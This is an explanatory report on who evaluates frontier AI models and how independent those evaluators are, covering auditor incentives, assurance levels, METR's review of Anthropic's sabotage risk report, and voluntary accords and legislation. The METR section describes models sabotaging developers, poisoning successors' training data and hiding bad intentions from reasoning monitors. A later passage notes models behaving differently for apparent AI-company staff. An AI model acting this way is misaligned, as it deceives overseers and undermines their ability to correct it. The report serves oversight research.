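- who must act on an urgent finding, and whom the evaluators can contact if that person does nothing;
- who pays for the computing and the staff time.

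## What makes an outside evaluator independent?

An evaluator can have excellent access to a company's systems and still have reasons to please the company. Outsiders can't observe those reasons directly, but they can ask six questions about the arrangement:

- Who selects the evaluator? A company that makes the choice can avoid evaluators with a reputation for strictness.
- Who pays? An evaluator that needs next year's fee may not want to upset the client.
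- Who sets the scope? A narrow question can leave out the company's worst problem.
- Who controls the text? Honest testing achieves little if the company can rewrite or block the report.
- Who can end the arrangement? An evaluator may soften a finding to keep its access.
- What other business do the two have? Brundage and colleagues note that the energy company Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

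The table gives typical answers for five arrangements.

| | Company tests itself | Reciprocal evaluation | Paid auditor | Donor-funded evaluator with free model access | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects | The company | The two companies | The company | The company, by deciding whom to admit | The government |
| Pays | The company | Usually each for its own tests | The company | Donors, with free model use from the company | Taxpayers |
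| Sets the scope | The company | The tester | Both, by contract | The evaluator, within its access | The institute, within its access |
| Controls the text | The company | The tester, within agreed limits | Depends on the contract | The evaluator, often subject to redactions | The institute and its government |
| Can end it | The company | Either company | The company | The company | The company, where testing is voluntary |
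| Other business | Staff depend on the company for their jobs | They compete for customers | Often consulting | Social ties and possible future jobs | The government may buy or promote the company's products |

A company can make its testers more independent by having them report to the board instead of the managers who launch products, but they still work for the company. US aviation regulators came to rely heavily on Boeing employees to check aircraft on their behalf, and Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. According to Brundage and colleagues, 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management in internal surveys, and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Two 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

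A rival has no reason to flatter the company it tests, and may even hope to find fault. But in a reciprocal evaluation it may hold back criticism, because that company is about to publish a report on the rival's models.

Paid auditors need enough clients to withstand losing one. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees can put its independence in doubt. An auditor with only five clients gets at least 20% of its fees from its largest client. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit because it has so few developers, or that auditors could also work for other kinds of businesses.

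Donations reduce this problem, but free model use is also a kind of payment. The AI agents in METR's Hugging Face investigation cost as much as some whole audits. An evaluator that gets this much computing for free may come to depend on the company's goodwill.

A government institute doesn't need the company's money, but its government may want a domestic company to succeed. Governments also publish little about their assessments, although the UK's institute shares more than most.

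### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to submit an annual report from an outside auditor. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this.

Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

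Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
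- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks more closely earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors under the old system also reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average. The new system raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which closed at least half the gap.

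The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out the truth. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The regulator adopted random assignment and rechecking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial.

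Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. The general lesson that the same people report differently under different incentives probably applies to AI evaluators, but the size of the effect probably doesn't.

Gujarat's factories were legally required to get an audit, and the state could close factories that refused or cut off their electricity, whereas AI companies can mostly turn evaluators away. Pollution is also much easier to check than AI risk. Two people can measure emissions from the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit, but no instrument measures the chance that a model will sabotage its developer's research.

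Assigning auditors at random works only if they can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but AI has only a few specialist evaluators. It would make little sense, for example, to send a biosecurity group to inspect how a company monitors its AI agents.

Random rechecks would be easier to copy. A second evaluator could repeat 20% of the first one's tests, chosen at random after the work was finished. If the first evaluator had softened ten results, the repeated tests would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). This would work for test scores and transcript grading, but two honest evaluators could still disagree about what the results mean.

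### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much an evaluator verified. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give very uncertain estimates of the cost.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors still take on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, and some internal information | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
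| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access, logs, internal documents, and interviews across the company | That the parts they didn't sample are similar, and that nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
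| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company says it always completes its safety tests before releasing a model. At AAL-1, auditors would read the policy and ask key staff about it. At AAL-2, they would also inspect the records of a particular release and repeat some of the tests. At AAL-3, they would follow release decisions as they happened. At AAL-4, they would also look for models that the company had trained in secret.

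The levels describe how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, so a high level doesn't mean that a company is safe. After an AAL-4 audit, the auditors could be very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

The independence rules also become stricter at each level. AAL-1 requires only standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds a waiting period for people who move between the company and the auditor and limits dependence on a single client. At AAL-3, funding must come from someone other than the company. AAL-4 requires several separately chosen teams and probably a government's involvement.

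Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow during 2027 if major investment began soon. METR's study of Anthropic that autumn had some features of AAL-2 but covered only one question.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

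Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. In the report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report covers nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. According to the report, Anthropic wanted practice at making such a case before its own policy required one.

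METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that began on 20 August and ended with publication on 28 October. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a review by its own stress-testing team, and samples of test data. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on.

One assumption was that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that might teach it to hide bad intentions when writing out its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. This is a good argument for outside review, because Anthropic already had the relevant information but hadn't examined it closely enough until METR asked.

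METR also tried to check whether Anthropic's answers were honest by asking to interview employees who hadn't seen them. By the time it published, it had managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4 compared with earlier models.

The review fits AAL-1 because it lasted about ten weeks, focused on particular models, and relied heavily on the company's statements. METR acknowledged that its methods wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game the process. Three people from METR co-wrote Brundage's paper, but they had little to gain from placing METR's work at the lowest level.

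Judged by the six questions, the review was more independent in payment than in control. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic chose METR and set most of the agenda by writing the report under review. Anthropic could also review METR's text before publication because the two had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic made no changes, and METR said the process hadn't altered its conclusions or tone.

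METR agreed that the risk was low. It found six significant problems and 17 minor ones in an earlier version, and three significant and nine minor ones in the last version it saw. Its main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without ever writing about them, which Anthropic's tests could miss. The internal team also agreed with the overall conclusion but questioned some of the arguments. Bowman and colleagues report that the two reviews contributed to changes in how Anthropic trains its models.

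METR's later reviews make it easier to see how a company's revisions affect the evaluator's opinion. METR (2026) published its opinions on both the February and March versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how they differed. METR (2026) also published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's argument about automated research.

### Minimum conditions and Anthropic's plans

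In September 2026, after several companies had promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and SecureBio. Its letter sets five conditions:

1. Frontier developers should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. Evaluators should control their own text, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
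2. Each company should host several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for specific reasons, such as security and privacy, and within a time limit.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
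5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

These conditions would prevent a repeat of Enron's consulting arrangement and make it harder to suppress a finding. But they let a company select its evaluators and pay them a fee that doesn't depend on the result. In Gujarat, the new system took both decisions away from the factories. Some signatories run evaluation organisations that would benefit if companies hosted more evaluators.

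Anthropic's plans meet part of this standard. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic is hosting six METR evaluators and can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

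Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Judging by the six questions, the answer seems to depend on details that Anthropic still controls. It picks the evaluators, can stop inviting them, and can remove evidence it considers commercially sensitive, as it did from METR's autumn study. A firm as large as Accenture is unlikely to depend on one evaluation fee, so the nature and value of its other work with Anthropic matter more.

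### Who else could pay?

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $20 billion would pay $10 million, enough for up to ten AAL-2 audits at Brundage's lowest estimate.

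An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for evaluators, rotate those who had worked with one company for too long, and give them a protected way to report interference. Philanthropists could also contribute to the fund.

This would remove the direct payment from a company to its evaluator, but companies would still have influence if they could cut their contributions or choose who runs the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the industry's own Frontier Model Forum should start the fund, so the rules would need to keep the companies out of the fund's decisions. Under the formula, a developer that rents its computers could pay much less than one that buys them for an equally dangerous model, because renting involves less capital spending. A charge based on total spending on computing would be fairer.

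Brundage and colleagues discuss other sources, including regulators, insurers and large business customers. Insurers have a strong reason to want an accurate answer, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, and they might care less about harms they wouldn't have to pay for. The paper doesn't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence about which works best.

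### Can independent evaluators do the job?

Strict independence rules could leave too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on this kind of evaluation, including roughly 15–20 at Apollo Research and 21–50 at METR. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team.

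Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company but let other experts contribute if they disclosed any shares they owned. A lead auditor could also hire specialists from several organisations, including security firms that already do similar work. This is a reasonable compromise, as long as the lead auditor knows enough to challenge the specialists.

Dependence on access is harder to fix, because it affects even evaluators that take no money. Working inside the company adds social pressure, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo shares this worry but says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Keeping evaluators outside the company would therefore protect their independence but make their evaluations worse.

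Using several evaluators would help, since a company would find it harder to punish all of them. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, to discourage refusals. But a company can avoid this by not inviting auditors, unless a law or an important customer requires an audit.

Evaluation methods may also be too slow to keep up with new models. METR's 2025 review dealt mainly with Opus 4, and Anthropic had released newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, before the review came out. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

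Even an evaluator's identity can affect the results. Krywko describes research by the non-profit Transluce in which models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator using an employee's account might not see how a model responds to the public. Evaluators can reduce this problem by also testing through ordinary accounts.

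To keep findings from going out of date, Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as a company's management, once or twice a year, and monitoring model behaviour automatically and continuously. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the company changed something the conclusion depended on. This wouldn't make slow tests faster, but customers would know when to stop relying on the results.

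Finally, an audit can reassure people without examining what matters most to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

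Clear reporting is a partial answer. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state its assurance level, what it left out and why. METR's review did much of this, so readers could see that it covered sabotage by particular models but not, for example, whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. A company could still advertise that it had "passed an independent audit" without mentioning these limits, so the auditor needs the right to correct the company in public.

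## How do voluntary agreements and standards affect who does the testing?

Companies can usually avoid an independent audit by not arranging one. Voluntary agreements and standards make this harder, because a company that has publicly promised to bring in outside testers has to explain why if it doesn't. Even so, companies have done most of the testing themselves so far. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that carried them out and their funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations evaluated systems from several developers, and some received money from developers whose systems they helped to evaluate. The count excludes any outside work that the system cards don't cite, so the share of external testing may be higher.

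### Why promises and tests need each other

A promise to keep AI safe means little until somebody decides how to check it. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but each company chose its own tests. If a company measures how much its model helps with bioweapons by giving it a quiz about microbes, its promise only limits the model's score on that quiz.

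Binding law also depends on shared protocols. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But many dangerous abilities have no agreed protocol, and the International Network's first guidance leaves out most of those abilities.

Outside testing also needs soft law, such as voluntary agreements and standards, because each company has reasons to let its rivals go first. Testing takes up staff time, may delay a release and could produce an embarrassing finding, while much of the benefit, such as public trust in AI, goes to the whole industry. If six companies promise to hire auditors by the same date, none of them falls behind the others by doing so, and a company that misses the date will stand out.

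Soft law can also make internal testing look more independent than it is. The researchers Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies use standards to lend authority to evaluations they design themselves. For example, a company could truthfully write that it evaluated a model "in line with recognised standards" when those standards require only a documented process. The company would have chosen the tasks, the pass mark and the grader, and nobody at a standards body would have seen the model.

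Readers can check which parts of the evaluation protocol a standard fixes. AILuminate fixes the prompts and the scoring, so a company can't choose easier prompts for the official test. If a standard fixes only the record-keeping, the company's evaluation is still internal, though better documented.

### The case for soft law

Voluntary agreements are usually quicker to put in place than legislation. The six companies that signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, 93 days after signing. Legislators usually need longer than that to agree on the text of a law.

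A voluntary framework is also easier to revise than a law. Google DeepMind could publish a new version of its safety framework when it wanted to, but the EU had to amend a law to give its member states another year to set up regulatory sandboxes. Evaluation methods change every few months, so a law that named particular benchmarks would soon require companies to run tests that had become too easy for their models.

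Soft law can cross borders more easily than binding law. The government institutes in the International Network agreed on testing guidance even though none of them can make rules for another country. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November, calls the risks and opportunities of frontier models "inherently global" and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. A declaration can get several governments to support the same aim, but they still need a protocol before anyone can test for it.

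The drawback to all three advantages is that a company that can strengthen its commitments without asking anyone can also weaken them. It is most likely to want to do so when a test result could delay or stop a release.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which relays much of the text, each company has to set up four layers of controls and audits:

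1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls are working.
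4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements and links its wording on hacking to recent incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says it formalises self-regulation. According to the accord's text, laws or regulations may make sense later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser who did not sign it, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

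The accord originally had no deadlines. An administration task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took charge of implementing it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December, the task force agreed dates with the six companies, among them SpaceX, which now includes xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

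| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

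These dates make the accord much easier to check, because by January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But as Stan points out, the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is also weaker than the others, since the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

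The order of the deadlines creates another problem, because companies have to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. An auditor hired that early could help make the standards stricter, but would then be judging rules it had helped write. If the auditor doesn't help, the company can write standards it already meets.

### What the accord's auditors would examine

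Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". They don't have to find out independently what a model can do, so they could meet the requirement without running any capability tests.

Even an audit of the controls could be shallow or deep. Suppose a company uses software to detect AI agents that break into other systems, and its policy says staff must review every alert within an hour. An auditor picks 40 old alerts, finds that staff reviewed all of them in time, and correctly reports that the review process is operating as intended. A second auditor stages 50 harmless break-ins, and the software raises an alert for only 35. The first audit couldn't have found this fault, because a missed break-in leaves no alert to review.

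Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not specifying who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, one might hire the firm that helped design its controls.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who can do this work. The criticism is still right, because the accord's four layers contain no definition. The conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum published in the same month show that a definition was possible.

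Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, independent review of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Accreditation might favour established assurance firms over small research groups that know more about dangerous abilities. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. A company could hire one of each to cover both sets of skills, although the accord requires only one auditor or evaluator.

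Companies that waited for the December meeting also had only four weeks to find an auditor, in a field with few specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic had an advantage because they had already signed agreements with outside assessors. The others may turn to large accounting or security firms that can start quickly but are more used to checking procedures than testing models.

The public may learn little from the results. Under the accord, auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires publication. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company and its evaluators agree to publish only a summary, they may disagree about which findings to include, which could delay publication or remove important context. If the company can withdraw before publication, readers might learn only that a review took place.

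The six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Anyone in the United States can download and use Chinese developers' models.

### Government testing before release

Companies can also keep a promise of outside testing by giving the government early access to their models. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models before wider release. A government can offer resources that private evaluators usually lack. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, which treats existing voluntary commitments as building blocks for federal rules, mentions classified intelligence, expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, and secure computers.

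Three months after the order, the administration had not published the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations complained about this in a letter to Trump on 9 September. The signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might need to keep some details secret, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure of the reviews.

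The letter argues that the public can't hold officials to account for a review whose rules it can't see. It also argues that a framework only the largest companies have read could disadvantage smaller developers and open-source projects, and that Congress needs to know how the reviews work before it turns them into law.

The second argument is the most specific to testing. If a large developer knows in advance that the government looks for a certain kind of hacking ability, it can run the same sort of test itself and add safeguards before the review. A small developer without the framework may find out about the problem only when officials object to its model.

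A secret framework also makes it hard to judge what the government's approval means. Reviewers who spend three weeks trying to break a model's safeguards provide much more assurance than reviewers who only read the developer's own results, but outsiders would see the same approval in both cases. The government could fix this by explaining how officials built and checked the tests, as Canada's institute recommends, without revealing dangerous questions.

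Calling the framework voluntary may also understate its effect. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a proposed licensing system, which would require developers to get approval before a release, as in effect formalising what the administration already does. A company that depends on government contracts or goodwill may not feel free to refuse a review. This pressure can get evaluators better access than a request alone would, but without published rules, companies have little protection against unfair treatment.

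### Formal standards

Formal standards are more precise than political pledges, but most cover how a company organises its testing rather than what score a model should get.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by two international standards organisations, is the best-known voluntary AI standard. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures that a company uses to develop or deploy AI responsibly. The company has to assess risks, keep records and carry out internal audits. It can then pay an outside body to certify that it meets the requirements. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified.

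ISO has also addressed the question that the White House accord leaves open, through a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out the competence and impartiality that certification bodies need. But the certificate covers the company's management system, and the certifier doesn't have to test a model for dangerous abilities. A company could have an excellent procedure for reviewing test results and still use tests that are too easy.

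The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives companies more freedom over who does the testing. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, recommends involving internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. A company can therefore follow this advice without outside testing by using a different internal team. NIST's more recent drafts on automated benchmarks and test design are more technical, and also leave companies to decide who runs the tests.

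A formal standard can move testing from outsiders to the company. For certain biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, Article 43 of the AI Act lets a company assess its own system if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. If the company hasn't fully applied them, or if they don't exist, it has to use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

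The reasoning is that a detailed standard leaves less to the assessor's judgement, so it matters less who does the assessment. That makes sense for measurements that different people can easily repeat, such as a system's error rate on a fixed set of photographs. Relying on it would be much riskier for frontier models. When the government institutes ran common tests, their results depended on prompts, graders and settings that a written procedure may not fully specify. A company under pressure could choose the ones that suited it.

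For most other high-risk uses in the Act, such as software that ranks job applicants, companies can assess their own systems in any case. Buyers therefore shouldn't assume that an outsider has tested a product that complies with the AI Act.

### How the EU made outside testing harder to avoid

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, shows how a voluntary agreement can gain legal significance without becoming law itself. Companies choose whether to sign it, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for providers of the most powerful models. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

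The Act leaves companies free to choose between internal and independent external testing. The code is stricter and requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. To qualify, outsiders need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, suitable security, and an agreement to protect commercially sensitive information. After release, signatories should also give outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards.

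The rule on evaluation before release has two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do without them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but found no one suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

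The first exception avoids wasting scarce experts' time on minor updates. But the company will base much of its comparison of the new model with the old one on its own tests, so an internal evaluation can determine whether an external one takes place. If weak elicitation makes the new model look no more capable than the old one, the company may not bring in the external evaluators who would have noticed the mistake.

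The second exception is necessary because there may be too few evaluators. But it also gives companies less reason to offer attractive terms. An evaluator may turn down a job with little time, poor access and strict limits on publication, and the company could then report that nobody suitable was available. The Commission could make this harder by asking to see the terms of the offer.

The code also leaves the depth of testing open. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. A company that offers only black-box access and one that offers white-box access might both believe they comply.

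Even so, the code has one great advantage over the White House accord, because a public authority with its own powers can ask a company to justify its choices. Meta signed the accord, which demands much less, but refused to sign the code in July 2025. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, which contains the testing rules. This fits a general pattern in soft law, in which stronger commitments attract fewer signatures and lose some of the companies they were meant to cover. The EU can accept that loss more easily because the AI Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

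### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore enforce a company's own policy. Developers must also describe how they use third parties and report how far outsiders were involved, but the law doesn't require outside testing, so a company could comply by reporting no outside involvement.

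A law that penalises companies for breaking their own voluntary commitments may discourage ambitious promises. A company that promises white-box testing by three organisations but arranges only two risks a penalty it could have avoided by promising nothing. Many frameworks already use phrases such as "where appropriate", and such a law gives lawyers another reason to keep that wording.

SB 315 in Illinois deals with outside scrutiny more directly, through a yearly independent audit. A company can't avoid such an audit by writing a vaguer framework. But a yearly schedule is slow compared with the pace of model releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and its successor ten weeks apart in autumn 2026, so an annual audit could easily miss several generations of models unless the auditors also examined how the company had made each decision.

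Three proposals in Congress would create national rules. Hashim and colleagues report that all of them would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. As of 4 December 2026, none had become law.

| Proposal | Form | Who would do the testing | Special feature |
|---|---|---|---|
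| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators working inside companies | Tests before internal as well as external use |

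The SAFE AI Act would change the most about who does the testing. Its evaluators would work for the government, and a company couldn't withdraw their access. They would also test models before the company's own staff used them, which matters because several of the 2026 incidents began inside companies. However, the government would need to recruit many experts, and companies can usually pay them more.

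The draft law would also be slow to take effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the measures wouldn't apply for 18 months, which means July 2028 even if the draft became law on 1 January 2027. Voluntary arrangements would have to cover the time in between, so the details of the accord matter even to people who would prefer a law.

The other two bills rely on independent verification organisations, or IVOs. A public body approves private organisations to verify AI systems and then supervises them. This would fill the gap that Desai found in the accord. But if a company could choose and pay any organisation on the approved list, it would have the same influence over its auditor that Gujarat's factories once had over theirs.

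*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests that an independent verification organization give its full report, including confidential information, to both the developer and the supervising body. Businesses that use the model would learn how it performs in their own setting, but not the developer's trade secrets. Lessons from many evaluations, such as common faults and which measurement tools worked, would be shared anonymously. Sending the full report to the supervising body is the most important of these suggestions, because the developer would no longer be the only one that knew about a bad result.

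### Do companies keep their promises?

From 2023, companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included internal and external security testing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues wrote a detailed scoring guide for the eight commitments and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

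The scores measure public evidence of compliance, so a company that kept a promise without telling anyone would lose marks. This probably affects the score for securing model weights more than most, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But a pledge that outsiders can't check gives the public little reassurance, even if the company keeps it.

Outside testing also does little good if companies ignore the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Casper, Singh and colleagues, looked for public evidence of how companies had responded. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 separate findings and narrowed these down in stages.

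| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Adverse results that also met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

A company's action counted as a response only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) received such a response. The researchers used developers' own safety frameworks to decide which results might pose a hazard, so companies can't easily dismiss the findings as concerns they had never accepted.

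The 86% figure is still an upper limit on how often companies failed to act. A company might have fixed a weakness quietly, fixed it without crediting the evaluator, or withdrawn the model by the time the report came out. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have responded to 102 of the 179, or 57%, and the public record would look the same. The Belfer Center study concludes only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

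Companies fix some faults quickly, as Anthropic did after METR's first visit and OpenAI did after SecureBio's tests, but each evaluator was working with the company at the time. An outside group that publishes a report on a released model may have no contact at the company and no way to find out whether anyone there read it.

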